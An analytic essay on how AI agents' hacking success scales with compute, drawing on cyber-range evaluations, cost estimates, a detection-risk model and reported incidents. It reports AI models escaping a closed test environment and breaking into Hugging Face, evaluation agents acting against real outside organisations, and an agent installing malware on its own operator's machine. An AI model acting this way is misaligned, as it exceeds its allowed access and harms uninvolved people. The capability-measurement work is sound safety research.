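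AISI's curves don't support the strong version of Breunig's argument. Breunig wrote that none of the models given 100 million tokens showed signs of diminishing returns, but the chart's token axis is logarithmic, so even a straight line means that each further step takes more tokens than the last. McFadyen and colleagues later found that Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving altogether. And if the number of tokens alone determined how far an attack got, 100 million tokens should take GLM-5.2 about as far as Mythos Preview.

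Sanfilippo's account doesn't fit the results perfectly either. If intelligence set a fixed limit, the same model should succeed every time or never, given enough tokens. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, so chance still played a large part, and more attempts would have raised the chance of at least one success. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still making progress at 100 million tokens, so if they have a limit on this network, the tests didn't reach it.

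Breunig and Sanfilippo were also arguing about different activities. The Last Ones measures how well a model can follow a chain of weaknesses that experts placed in a network. Breunig applied a result about this kind of intrusion to finding unknown flaws in software that defenders are trying to harden. Sanfilippo answered with an example of finding a flaw in code, which is weak evidence about moving through a network.

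The difference affects how quickly sampling saturates. A model that only reads code gets the same text on every attempt, so a new attempt can produce a different interpretation but no new facts. In a network, each scan or login can reveal new information, and each error message gives a clue to why a move failed, so the model can make better use of extra tokens. But the later steps of an intrusion depend on the earlier ones. If one step needs an insight that the model can't produce, and there is no way around it, the model will never reach the machines behind it. Sanfilippo's limit then applies to that step, and the average score levels off there however many tokens remain.

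In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found a similar contrast between activities in later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%, but 85% against 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On Zero Energy, the better protected range from AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Evidently, a model with a small lead on separate tasks can succeed consistently on a difficult network where the other model always fails.

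### Why one estimate was $12,500 and another $85

Breunig's argument also depends on what an attempt costs. Breunig put a 100-million-token attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten attempts. AISI later reported that a run of the same length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's higher price explains only a small part of the difference.

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Breunig's figure is exactly what 100 million tokens would cost at the output price, which is too high because most of the tokens an agent uses are input. At each turn, the harness normally sends the model the whole record of the attempt so far, and the model adds a short command. If the record averages 65,000 tokens, 100 million tokens last for about 1,500 turns, and nearly all of those tokens are text repeated from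 earlier turns.

Providers charge much less for this repeated text because they can store the results of processing it, which is called caching. According to Anthropic, rereading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price on most of its models. Opus 4.6 cost a fifth as much as Mythos Preview, as LLM Stats notes, which makes its prices $5 for input and $25 for output. One plausible division of a 100-million-token run would be:

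| Type of token | Share | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread from the cache | 97% | $0.50 | $48.50 |
| New text stored in the cache | 2% | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| Output | 1% | $25 | $25 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **$86** |

AISI doesn't give the actual shares, so this only shows that ordinary prices can produce a figure close to $85. But an average of $0.85 per million tokens is far below the normal input price of $5, so even without the table we can infer that most of the tokens were reread at a lower price.

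With the same mix of tokens, Mythos Preview would have cost about $425 per run, roughly a thirtieth of Breunig's estimate. Ten runs would have cost $4,250 and produced three completions, at about $1,400 each. The newer checkpoint's six completions would have cost about $700 each. Both costs per completion are slight overestimates, because a successful run stops before it uses its whole budget. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* has since listed prices from $8 for input and $40 for output, about a third of Mythos Preview's.

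Lower costs make Breunig's contest easier to enter, but they don't make models interchangeable. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. Paying for a better model is a waste of money when a cheap one can already do the work reliably.

A full run of V4-Pro on The Last Ones cost $1.19, so the price of one Opus 4.6 run would buy about 71 of them. But V4-Pro did worse on average than Sonnet 4.5, which stopped making progress well before the end of its budget. Unless V4-Pro's attempts fail at very different places, the other 70 runs would mostly get stuck where the first one did.

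## Have AI agents found routes that nobody had listed?

The experts who built The Last Ones made sure beforehand that an attacker could get through it. Test builders have good reason to do this, since nobody learns much when a model fails on a network that can't be breached. But this biases the test towards the search hypothesis, because someone has listed every move on a planted route before the test begins.

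In the earlier example of an intrusion with five steps and ten plausible moves at each, a planted route guarantees that at least one of the 100,000 sequences works. An agent that knows all the moves and keeps trying will eventually find it. Without a planted route, there might be no working sequence, and the agent would then need a move that isn't on the list.

A model can also succeed by remembering an answer instead of searching for a route or inventing one. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that tests of AI attackers often depend on documented vulnerabilities and public write-ups, which a model may have read during training.

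### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range has no planted route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes it as the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, reviewed its design. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

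The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and follows many standard defensive practices. One of these is threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attacker might get in and what would stop each attempt. According to its abstract, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, aims to test whether models can find and exploit a path through such a network on their own.

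AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9 points out that passing a test is a different task from building one, although some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months of construction.

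GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability is somewhat uncertain after only twelve runs, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. The medians work out to roughly $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model was probably cheaper because it finished sooner.

The times also suggest that success wasn't pure luck. If a run had the same chance of succeeding in every hour, regardless of what it had already done, a median of 15.4 hours would imply that the fastest of twelve runs takes about 2 hours on average. The fastest would take 5 hours 18 minutes or longer only about 6% of the time. So the model probably had to complete some work before it could succeed. But that is true of any task with several steps, including an orderly search through known moves, so the calculation is evidence only against a search in which earlier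 work doesn't affect the chance of success.

The hypotheses the models formed, the experiments they ran and the tools they built are more interesting. AISI calls this work "original and experimental security research" and says it had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before. According to Thesis9, the models treated the range as an open problem instead of just applying known techniques. Constantin adds that they also repaired some tools.

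The tools are weaker evidence of originality than the hypotheses, because AISI had switched off internet access and the models may have written some programs that an ordinary attacker would have downloaded. But the models also couldn't look up published attacks during the test, so any technique they used came from their training or from what they learned in the network.

### An accidental foothold

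AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore don't show what the public could do with the released models, but testing without safeguards is the right choice for measuring the models' capabilities.

Automated controls protected the network, but no security team watched it or responded. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to explore. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because passing one test doesn't show the most that a model can do.

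More importantly here, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The runs therefore show how well the models can get from a foothold to the goal, but are poor evidence of how well they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

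The error also shows how a network without a planted route can still contain an accidental one. Experts had modelled the threats and reviewed the design, but the test still contained a mistake. Suppose a network has 1,000 settings that affect security, and careful builders get each one right 99.5% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 are right is less than 1%. Most mistakes wouldn't help an intruder, but a few might combine into a route made entirely of ordinary moves. A planner with a full description of the network, including its mistakes, would find that route almost immediately.

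GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, which is some evidence that Zero Energy required more than ordinary moves. Sol has a good command of those, since it does nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's short network-attack tasks. But Sol is worse than Astra at long operations, so it might have failed on an ordinary route because the route was long. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage scenarios, Irregular measured an average success rate of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra, which solved nine of the ten at least once.

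AISI says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The search hypothesis would gain support if a larger budget were enough. If Sol needed only a different prompt, then it could already carry out the necessary steps and lacked only direction. Running Sol again with several times the budget would help to distinguish between these explanations. The Astra models' 23 successes against Sol's none show that they are better attackers, but don't yet establish why.

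### Flaws in real products

Real products are a better place to look for unlisted moves, because their makers usually try to fix a flaw once somebody has listed it. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, including mobile devices, databases, hosted services and networks, all with their normal defences in place. Each model gets an objective that the testers can verify, but the testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look.

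Irregular, working with OpenAI, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| **All 226 challenges** | **34 (15%)** | **86 (38%)** |

The difficulty labels are predictions made beforehand, and below the Elite level they didn't predict the models' performance very well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Neither model seems able to solve the Elite challenges, at least with the budgets and prompts that Irregular used.

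GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. On the short network-attack tasks, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%, so those tasks couldn't have shown a larger improvement. The results therefore don't show that Astra improved mainly at finding its own way in and hardly at all at making familiar moves.

The 86 solved challenges aren't 86 discoveries either. Some challenges require a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known vulnerability in a realistic setting. Irregular does report that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited multiple zero-days that Sol had missed. It describes three flaws in general terms, because some may still be present in products that people are using:

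- One is in a widely used open-source database system, including the latest release at the time of the test.
- Another is in the part of a common browser that runs web code. The test had switched off a protective layer called the sandbox, so this flaw alone would not give an attacker full control of an ordinary browser.
- The third let an application on an up-to-date mobile device change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read.

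These findings are stronger evidence of new moves than anything in Booz Allen's test of a single unseen flaw, and the published account of that test was hard to interpret. In the mobile case, GPT-6 Astra worked out how the relevant parts of the system behaved, tried its idea on its own data, and confirmed that it worked before touching the target message. AISI saw the same pattern of hypothesis and experiment in Zero Energy.

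GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would also have cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. Astra therefore used less computation to reach its answers, which is what we would expect if it had better judgement about where to look.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy follows many but not all good defensive practices.

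### Is testing a hypothesis just another kind of search?

A defender of the search hypothesis can accept everything AISI reports and argue that the models are still searching. A model that forms a hypothesis, tests it, and moves on if it fails is searching through ideas instead of commands, and a larger budget lets it try more of them.

This describes the procedure correctly but leaves out most of what makes one attacker better than another. Suppose a protected service behaves oddly, and there are 1,000 equally likely explanations. An attacker who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. An attacker who understands what the explanations have in common can design experiments that each rule out half of those remaining, and will need only about 10.

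Neither attacker will succeed if the true explanation isn't among the 1,000. They then have to think of a new one, perhaps because a test gave a result that none of the existing explanations predicted. This is a search through every explanation that anyone could express only in the trivial sense that writing a novel is a search through every possible text. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^60 possible strings of 20 words. No attacker could test a meaningful fraction of them, so nearly all the work is in proposing the few worth testing.

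The objection is right that a model with worse hypotheses needs more computation. Suppose an intrusion needs one good hypothesis, and one in 20 of GPT-6 Astra's hypotheses is good, compared with one in 2,000 of Sol's. Sol then needs about 100 times as many tests, but it can still succeed. At this ratio, AISI's remark that Sol might have managed with more tokens would be true, although Sol would need an enormous number of them. More computation will still produce more successes, however original each model's ideas are.

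If the intrusion needs three good hypotheses, the gap between the models depends on when the attacker gets feedback. If the attacker can tell when each hypothesis is right, the stronger model needs about 60 tests and the weaker one about 6,000, which is still a ratio of 100. If the attacker learns only at the end whether all three were right, the models need about 8,000 (20^3) and 8 billion (2,000^3) tests, a ratio of a million. Extra tokens can therefore make up for weaker ideas much more easily in a network where each correct step produces a visible result. Strong security controls may remove some of that feedback, for example by refusing a request without giving a reason.

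### New moves and new combinations

A route can be new because it combines known moves in a new way or because it includes a new move. To tell which, evaluators could use the planners from the attack-graph research. Before the test, independent experts would list the moves they know, such as published vulnerabilities in the network's software and documented techniques for using them. If a model succeeded, evaluators would give a planner that list and a complete description of the network, including any mistakes discovered by then. If the planner could reproduce the model's route, the model had found a new combination of known moves. If it couldn't, the route included at least one move that wasn't on the list.

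A missing move might just be an oversight, like the ordinary ways of copying files missing from the attack graph that Lippmann and Ingols discuss. The experts would have to judge whether a competent colleague would have listed the move, without being swayed by how obvious it looks in hindsight.

As with Heelan's exploits, the answer depends on how specific the list is. The database and browser flaws that GPT-6 Astra found both involve memory corruption, in which a program's memory is altered in a way its developers didn't intend. Specialists have known about this kind of flaw for decades and could have listed "look for memory corruption in the database server", but none of them could have listed where this particular flaw was or how to use it. A planner needs those details and couldn't have got them by rearranging known vulnerabilities. By that standard, the flaws gave attackers new moves,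 though of a familiar kind. Irregular's three examples don't include a clear case of a technique that fits no existing category, which would be a much more radical invention.

A search can also produce a new move. GPT-6 Astra may have found the database flaw by checking many parts of the program for a familiar type of mistake. If so, it was searching for new moves rather than choosing among known ones. Breunig expects large budgets to make this kind of search succeed, while Sanfilippo expects weaker models to fail at it however long they try. GPT-6 Astra found flaws that Sol missed, which fits Sanfilippo's view somewhat better, but that could change if Sol found them in a much longer run.

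Irregular's results therefore show new moves in individual products. AISI's results show new routes through a network, meaning routes that the network's builders hadn't put there. Some of the steps were probably new too, given AISI's remarks about original research, but those remarks describe how the models worked, and a model can find a weakness by experimenting that a specialist would have recognised at once. Thesis9 reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's decision to place the Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. One criterion for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A new combination of known moves could also meet that criterion.

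GPT-6 Astra took part in both evaluations, so the model that got through Zero Energy can also find unknown flaws in real software. It may have found such flaws in the network, or it may have found a mistake that made doing so unnecessary.

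## What happens to search when a wrong move can end the intrusion?

On AISI's unwatched ranges, a failed move wastes little more than a model's time and tokens. In a real company, somebody who notices an intruder can disconnect machines and cancel passwords. The intruder may then lose everything it has gained, which would make its remaining tokens useless.

### Searching offline and searching live

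Sean Heelan raised this problem in January 2026, in the same post that predicted tokens would replace skilled people as the limit on attackers. Heelan sets two conditions for using tokens to get results. The agent must be able to explore possible solutions without human help, which takes suitable tools and basic judgement. It also needs a fast, accurate and automatic way to check whether a solution works.

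Heelan's exploit-writing experiment met both conditions. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $30. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in less than an hour each. The hardest challenge took GPT-5.2 about 50 million tokens and three hours. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel. More tokens kept producing solutions as the challenges got harder, and Heelan ran out of money before he found the limit of the models' ability.

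The interpreter was a fairly easy target, though. Heelan cautions that those in Chrome and Firefox have about ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex, so the result may not carry over to them.

Someone writing an exploit can do all the searching offline and take only the finished exploit to the target. But gaining entry, moving between machines, keeping access and copying data out require some searching inside the live network, where one wrong action can end the search for good. Heelan calls these tasks "fundamentally not about trading tokens for search space coverage" and says the experiment provides less information about them.

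Heelan suggests following progress indirectly, by watching whether companies start selling agents that fully automate the work of keeping an organization's live systems running. That work poses a similar problem, because an agent that deletes the main database doesn't get another try. In January Heelan knew of no company selling such agents. If they do go on sale, similar agents can probably work inside a victim's network too. The comparison is imperfect because administrators have permission to be on the network and nobody is trying to throw them out.

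### A ceiling on success

A small model shows how much the risk of detection matters. Suppose that each try at a move succeeds with probability *s*, alerts a defender who ends the intrusion with probability *h*, and otherwise changes nothing. After a try that changes nothing, the attacker is back where it started, so its chance *P* of ever succeeding satisfies

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *h*) × *P*

which gives *P* = *s*/(*s* + *h*). With a budget of *n* tries, the chance is *s*/(*s* + *h*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *h*)^*n*]. If *s* is 2%, the results are:

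| Tries the attacker can afford | No detection | *h* = 1% | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 30% | 15% |
| 40 | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| 200 | 98% | 67% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% | 17% |

On an unwatched network, going from 10 tries to 200 makes success almost certain. With a 10% risk of detection on each try, the same increase adds only 5 percentage points, because the average intrusion ends after about eight tries, even if the attacker could make many more. Doubling *s*, the chance that a try succeeds, to 4% raises the ceiling on overall success from 17% to 29%, which extra tries alone can't do. Halving *h*, the risk of detection, has the same effect because the ceiling depends on the ratio of *s* to *h*.

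The ceiling lowers the chance of success most in long intrusions, because it applies to every move. If an intrusion takes five moves and each has a ceiling of 67%, the attacker gets through all five at most 13% of the time. To complete 32 steps 60% of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview did on the unwatched network of The Last Ones, an attacker would need *s* to be about 60 times as large as *h* at every step.

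Detection also limits how far a weaker model can catch up by running more tests. In the earlier example, one in 20 of the stronger model's hypotheses was good, compared with one in 2,000 of the weaker model's, so the weaker model could catch up by running 100 times as many tests. If each test carries a 1% risk of detection, the stronger model succeeds 83% of the time and the weaker one 5%, even with unlimited compute.

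Computation can still help, because a defender may see what an agent does on the network but not what the model works out between moves. Using more tokens to read a scan carefully or compare options can raise *s* or lower *h* without adding any risk of detection. A planner can likewise compare millions of sequences of known moves before making one. The risk of detection therefore penalizes trial and error on the live network, and an attacker can avoid much of that by reasoning better or searching in private.

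The model makes strong assumptions. It treats tries as independent, with the same chances each time. But a failed try often teaches the attacker something, which raises *s*, and a series of failures may alert defenders, which raises *h*. If the move cannot work on that target, *s* is zero and every retry only adds risk. The model also ties detection to the number of tries. If detection depends more on how long the intruder has been inside, a faster attacker gets more tries before anyone responds, so computing power that speeds up the work becomes valuable again. Finally, the model assumes that detection ends the intrusion, which is often false.

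### Tests with defenders present

Evaluators have a practical reason to add defenders to their tests, because models fail fewer and fewer of the undefended ones. The research organisation RAND found that people using AI chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved its harder security challenges, even when given eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

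*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) reports tests of this kind with AI agents both attacking and defending. The attacker was always Opus 4.6. The tests, run on two networks, compared several ways of placing the defending agents and allowed 60 minutes per run.

| Defence | Flags captured on a network of 6 machines | Flags captured on a network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
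| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's main finding is that defenders cut attacker success from 41–100% to 0–55%, but those ranges omit some of its results. On the larger network, an attacker facing one guarded machine still took 60% to 70% of the flags, and in most of those runs it did at least as well as with no defender. The network had nine other web servers with the same weakness as the guarded one.

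The zeros in the table are also little evidence about detection. The defending agents needed between 3 and 15 minutes to lock down the machines, while an attacker facing no defenders took more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag, so the defenders had usually closed the way in before the attacker could capture a flag. In terms of the model, the defenders brought *s* close to zero, so *h* hardly mattered. On the larger network they did this by making every server unreachable. The study scored captured flags and machines, not whether staff could still do their work, and a company that cut off all its servers would suffer some of the same damage as from an attack.

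Detection mattered more in two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds training networks for governments and armed forces. The defender had administrators' passwords, full plans of the network and a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network, detection slowed the intrusion but didn't end it. With no defender, the attacker took over 11 machines in about 4 hours. Against a defender also running on Opus 4.6, it took over only 6 machines in 12 hours, but it still gained control of the central account system. The defender had noticed thousands of login attempts, blocked the attacker's address and changed the passwords, but it neglected the monitoring system, where the attacker found the new passwords.

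The other network, a military exercise with two organisations, is closer to what Heelan had in mind. The defender spotted the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for another six hours but captured no machines. With no defender, it had captured 16 machines, but that took about 48 hours over five sessions, and it captured only three in the first session of about 4 hours. The defended runs lasted at most 7 hours, so part of the difference is due to time. A weaker defending model also kept the attacker to zero, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute mainly to existing protections such as strong passwords.

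A follow-up used the same attacking model with instructions to imitate five known hacking groups. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran it 20 times against AI defenders, for about six hours each. The attacker broke into the company network in all 10 runs there and failed in all 10 runs on the military one, whichever group it imitated and whichever model defended. (The follow-up misquotes the earlier study as finding that defenders reduced attacker success *by* 0–55%. In the original, that is what the attackers still achieved.)

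If the chance of being caught on each try had decided these runs, we'd expect at least a few to have gone the other way. The uniform results suggest that each network's weaknesses mattered more than luck. Balassone and colleagues also report that the runs on the company network were settled within two to three hours, and that on the military network the attackers ended up repeating the same scans, so longer sessions would have changed nothing. That conclusion applies to Opus 4.6. A stronger model might have found something else to try, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which also makes the smaller of the two defending models. Two networks are also a narrow basis for a general claim about defenders.

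AI defenders have also faced human professionals. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes an American student competition in April in which security veterans attacked 11 networks. Teams of eight students defended ten of them, and a team of up to 32 AI agents entered by Anthropic defended the other with little human help. The AI team came seventh.

The attackers used agents too, with mixed results. While its operators were at lunch, one agent noticed new software that the AI team had installed, found the default password and broke in. Another began installing malicious software on its own operator's computer to learn what the software did. Mistakes like that raise *h* without any effort from the defender. The operators who relied most on agents still tried to catch serious mistakes before they did harm.

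### What ended real intrusions

The first large case on record is a campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with standard, freely available tools. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours, while a human worked for two to ten minutes.

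The human operators stepped in to decide when to go from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. A wrong move at these points could seriously harm the operation, so the arrangement fits Heelan's argument, although the group may have had other reasons for it. Heelan's condition about automatic checking was also hard to meet. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check it.

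Anthropic, the model's provider, stopped this campaign. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. An attacker who depends on a hosted model therefore has to worry about both the target's defenders and the model's provider. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has to worry only about the defenders, but until now has had to accept a weaker model.

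The second case was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were looking for answers to the security test they were taking. Nobody directed them at Hugging Face, so this case is better evidence than the espionage campaign of what agents can do alone on a defended network.

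The victim's records give a rough estimate of *h*. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts 17,613 actions over four and a half days, the last two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put about 12,700 of those actions between 11 July, when the agents got in, and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off. Forlini notes that most of the actions in the whole campaign failed. One expulsion in 12,700 actions is a risk of about 0.008% per action. At that rate, an attacker whose moves work only once in a thousand tries would still succeed 93% of the time, and a large token budget would help nearly as much as on an unwatched network.

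That estimate is probably too favourable to attackers in general, because people hear about intrusions that got far and rarely about ones a defender stopped at the third action. The actions also weren't independent tries, since they formed about 6,280 clusters.

Time may also have mattered more than the number of actions. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend and carried out 7,677 actions on the Saturday, or about one every 11 seconds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort warnings, eventually linked several signals and exposed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. If the delay was in the human response, the same agents would have had far fewer tries on a network where someone reacted within an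 hour.

Other intruders have needed much less than a weekend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal case in which an attacker using Claude went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The AI defender in the military exercise, which shut its attacker out after 48 minutes, would have been fast enough to stop this, but a team that read its alerts the next morning would have been too late.

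Hugging Face ended the intrusion without help from OpenAI, the models' developer. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen passwords when OpenAI contacted it about them on 20 July. A week later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the team found that agents in one of its own routine evaluations had been acting against real people and organisations outside.

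### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker can answer Heelan's objection by moving the search offline again. It can buy or download the product it expects to find, fail on it as often as necessary, and then use only what works. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents tested exploit code on laboratory copies of network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. For this part of an intrusion, using more tokens produces more results, as in Heelan's experiment.

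But an attacker can copy only the parts of a network it knows about. To learn enough to copy the whole network accurately, it has to explore the real one, where a wrong move can end the intrusion.

Suppose an intrusion needs two moves, each with *s* at 2% and *h* at 10%. The attacker succeeds at both 2.8% of the time. If rehearsal raises *s* for one of them to 50%, the ceiling for that move goes from 17% to 83%, and the attacker's overall chance rises fivefold, to 14%. Even perfect rehearsal of that move would raise the overall chance only to 17%, because the attacker still has to work out the other move live. Rehearsal therefore restores most of the value of compute against standard products in standard configurations, but much less of it against anything specific to one organisation.

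### Attacking many targets

An attacker who doesn't care which victim it gets can also treat each network as one try. With a 17% chance at each target, ten targets give an 84% chance of at least one success, and 30 give more than 99%. The expected number of successes rises in proportion to the number of targets, so using compute to attack more of them helps, even though it doesn't raise the maximum chance of success at each network.

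This works only while the attempts remain separate. Victims warn one another, vendors patch the flaw the attacker is using, and a provider that bans an account stops every intrusion running on it, as happened to the espionage group with 30 targets. The same formula then applies to the whole campaign. If each target brings a 17% chance of success and a 5% chance of ending the campaign, the attacker has a 77% chance of ever breaking into any target, no matter how many are left on its list.

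Attacking many targets doesn't help an intruder get into a particular one. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found one method that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and more than a dozen different approaches to it all failed.

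## What returns to inference compute should a forecaster expect?

An agent can use a larger token budget to make fresh attempts, repair a failed step, or finish a task that was too long for the old budget. Returns follow a different curve for each use, but published results usually average over many tasks, and the average can look much the same whichever use produced it. A forecaster estimating the effect of ten times the tokens should therefore start with a single task and build up to the average.

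### Fresh attempts at one task

By the earlier formula, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. Reaching a 90% chance therefore takes ln 0.1 / ln(1 − *p*) attempts, which is roughly 2.3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 |
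| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0 | No number suffices | No number suffices |

AISI reported a cost of about $85 for a long run with Opus 4.6. At that price, 45 attempts cost about $3,800 and 2,302 cost nearly $200,000. After 100 failures in a row, the success rate per attempt, *p*, could be zero, or it could be 2%, in which case 114 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

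The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024), a small open model attempted 128 maths problems up to 10,000 times each. It produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best success rate among methods for picking out the right answer without an answer key rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Attackers can usually recognise success more easily, for example by checking whether a password opens an account.

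### Why the average rises slowly

Brown and colleagues also tested repeated attempts at fixing real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every task, five attempts would have solved 58%. Five attempts actually solved about 30%, because the model kept solving the easy tasks again and rarely solved the hard ones.

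A made-up test with five equal groups of tasks has the same pattern:

| Attempts per task | *p* = 50% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 0 | 29% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 0 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0 | 80% |

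Each group of tasks goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved over a fairly narrow range of attempts, but the average success rate across groups climbs slowly, by 18 to 20 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, until only the impossible tasks are left.

On a single task, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrinks exponentially with *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average over many tasks shrinks only as a power law, *k*^−*b*, if the number of tasks with a success chance near *p* per attempt is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) as *p* approaches zero. If tasks are spread evenly between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, then *b* = 1 and the share still unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 leave 1%. If every task had a 50% chance instead, seven attempts would leave less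 than 1%. With a smaller *b*, a larger share of tasks are very hard. At *b* = 0.3, halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of attempts by about ten.

One exception supports this account. Schaeffer and colleagues studied data on repeated attempts to make models answer harmful prompts. Against one model, Llama 3 8B, success rose faster than a power law. All 159 prompts had more than a tiny chance of success, so there was no long tail of hard cases to slow the rise in the average success rate.

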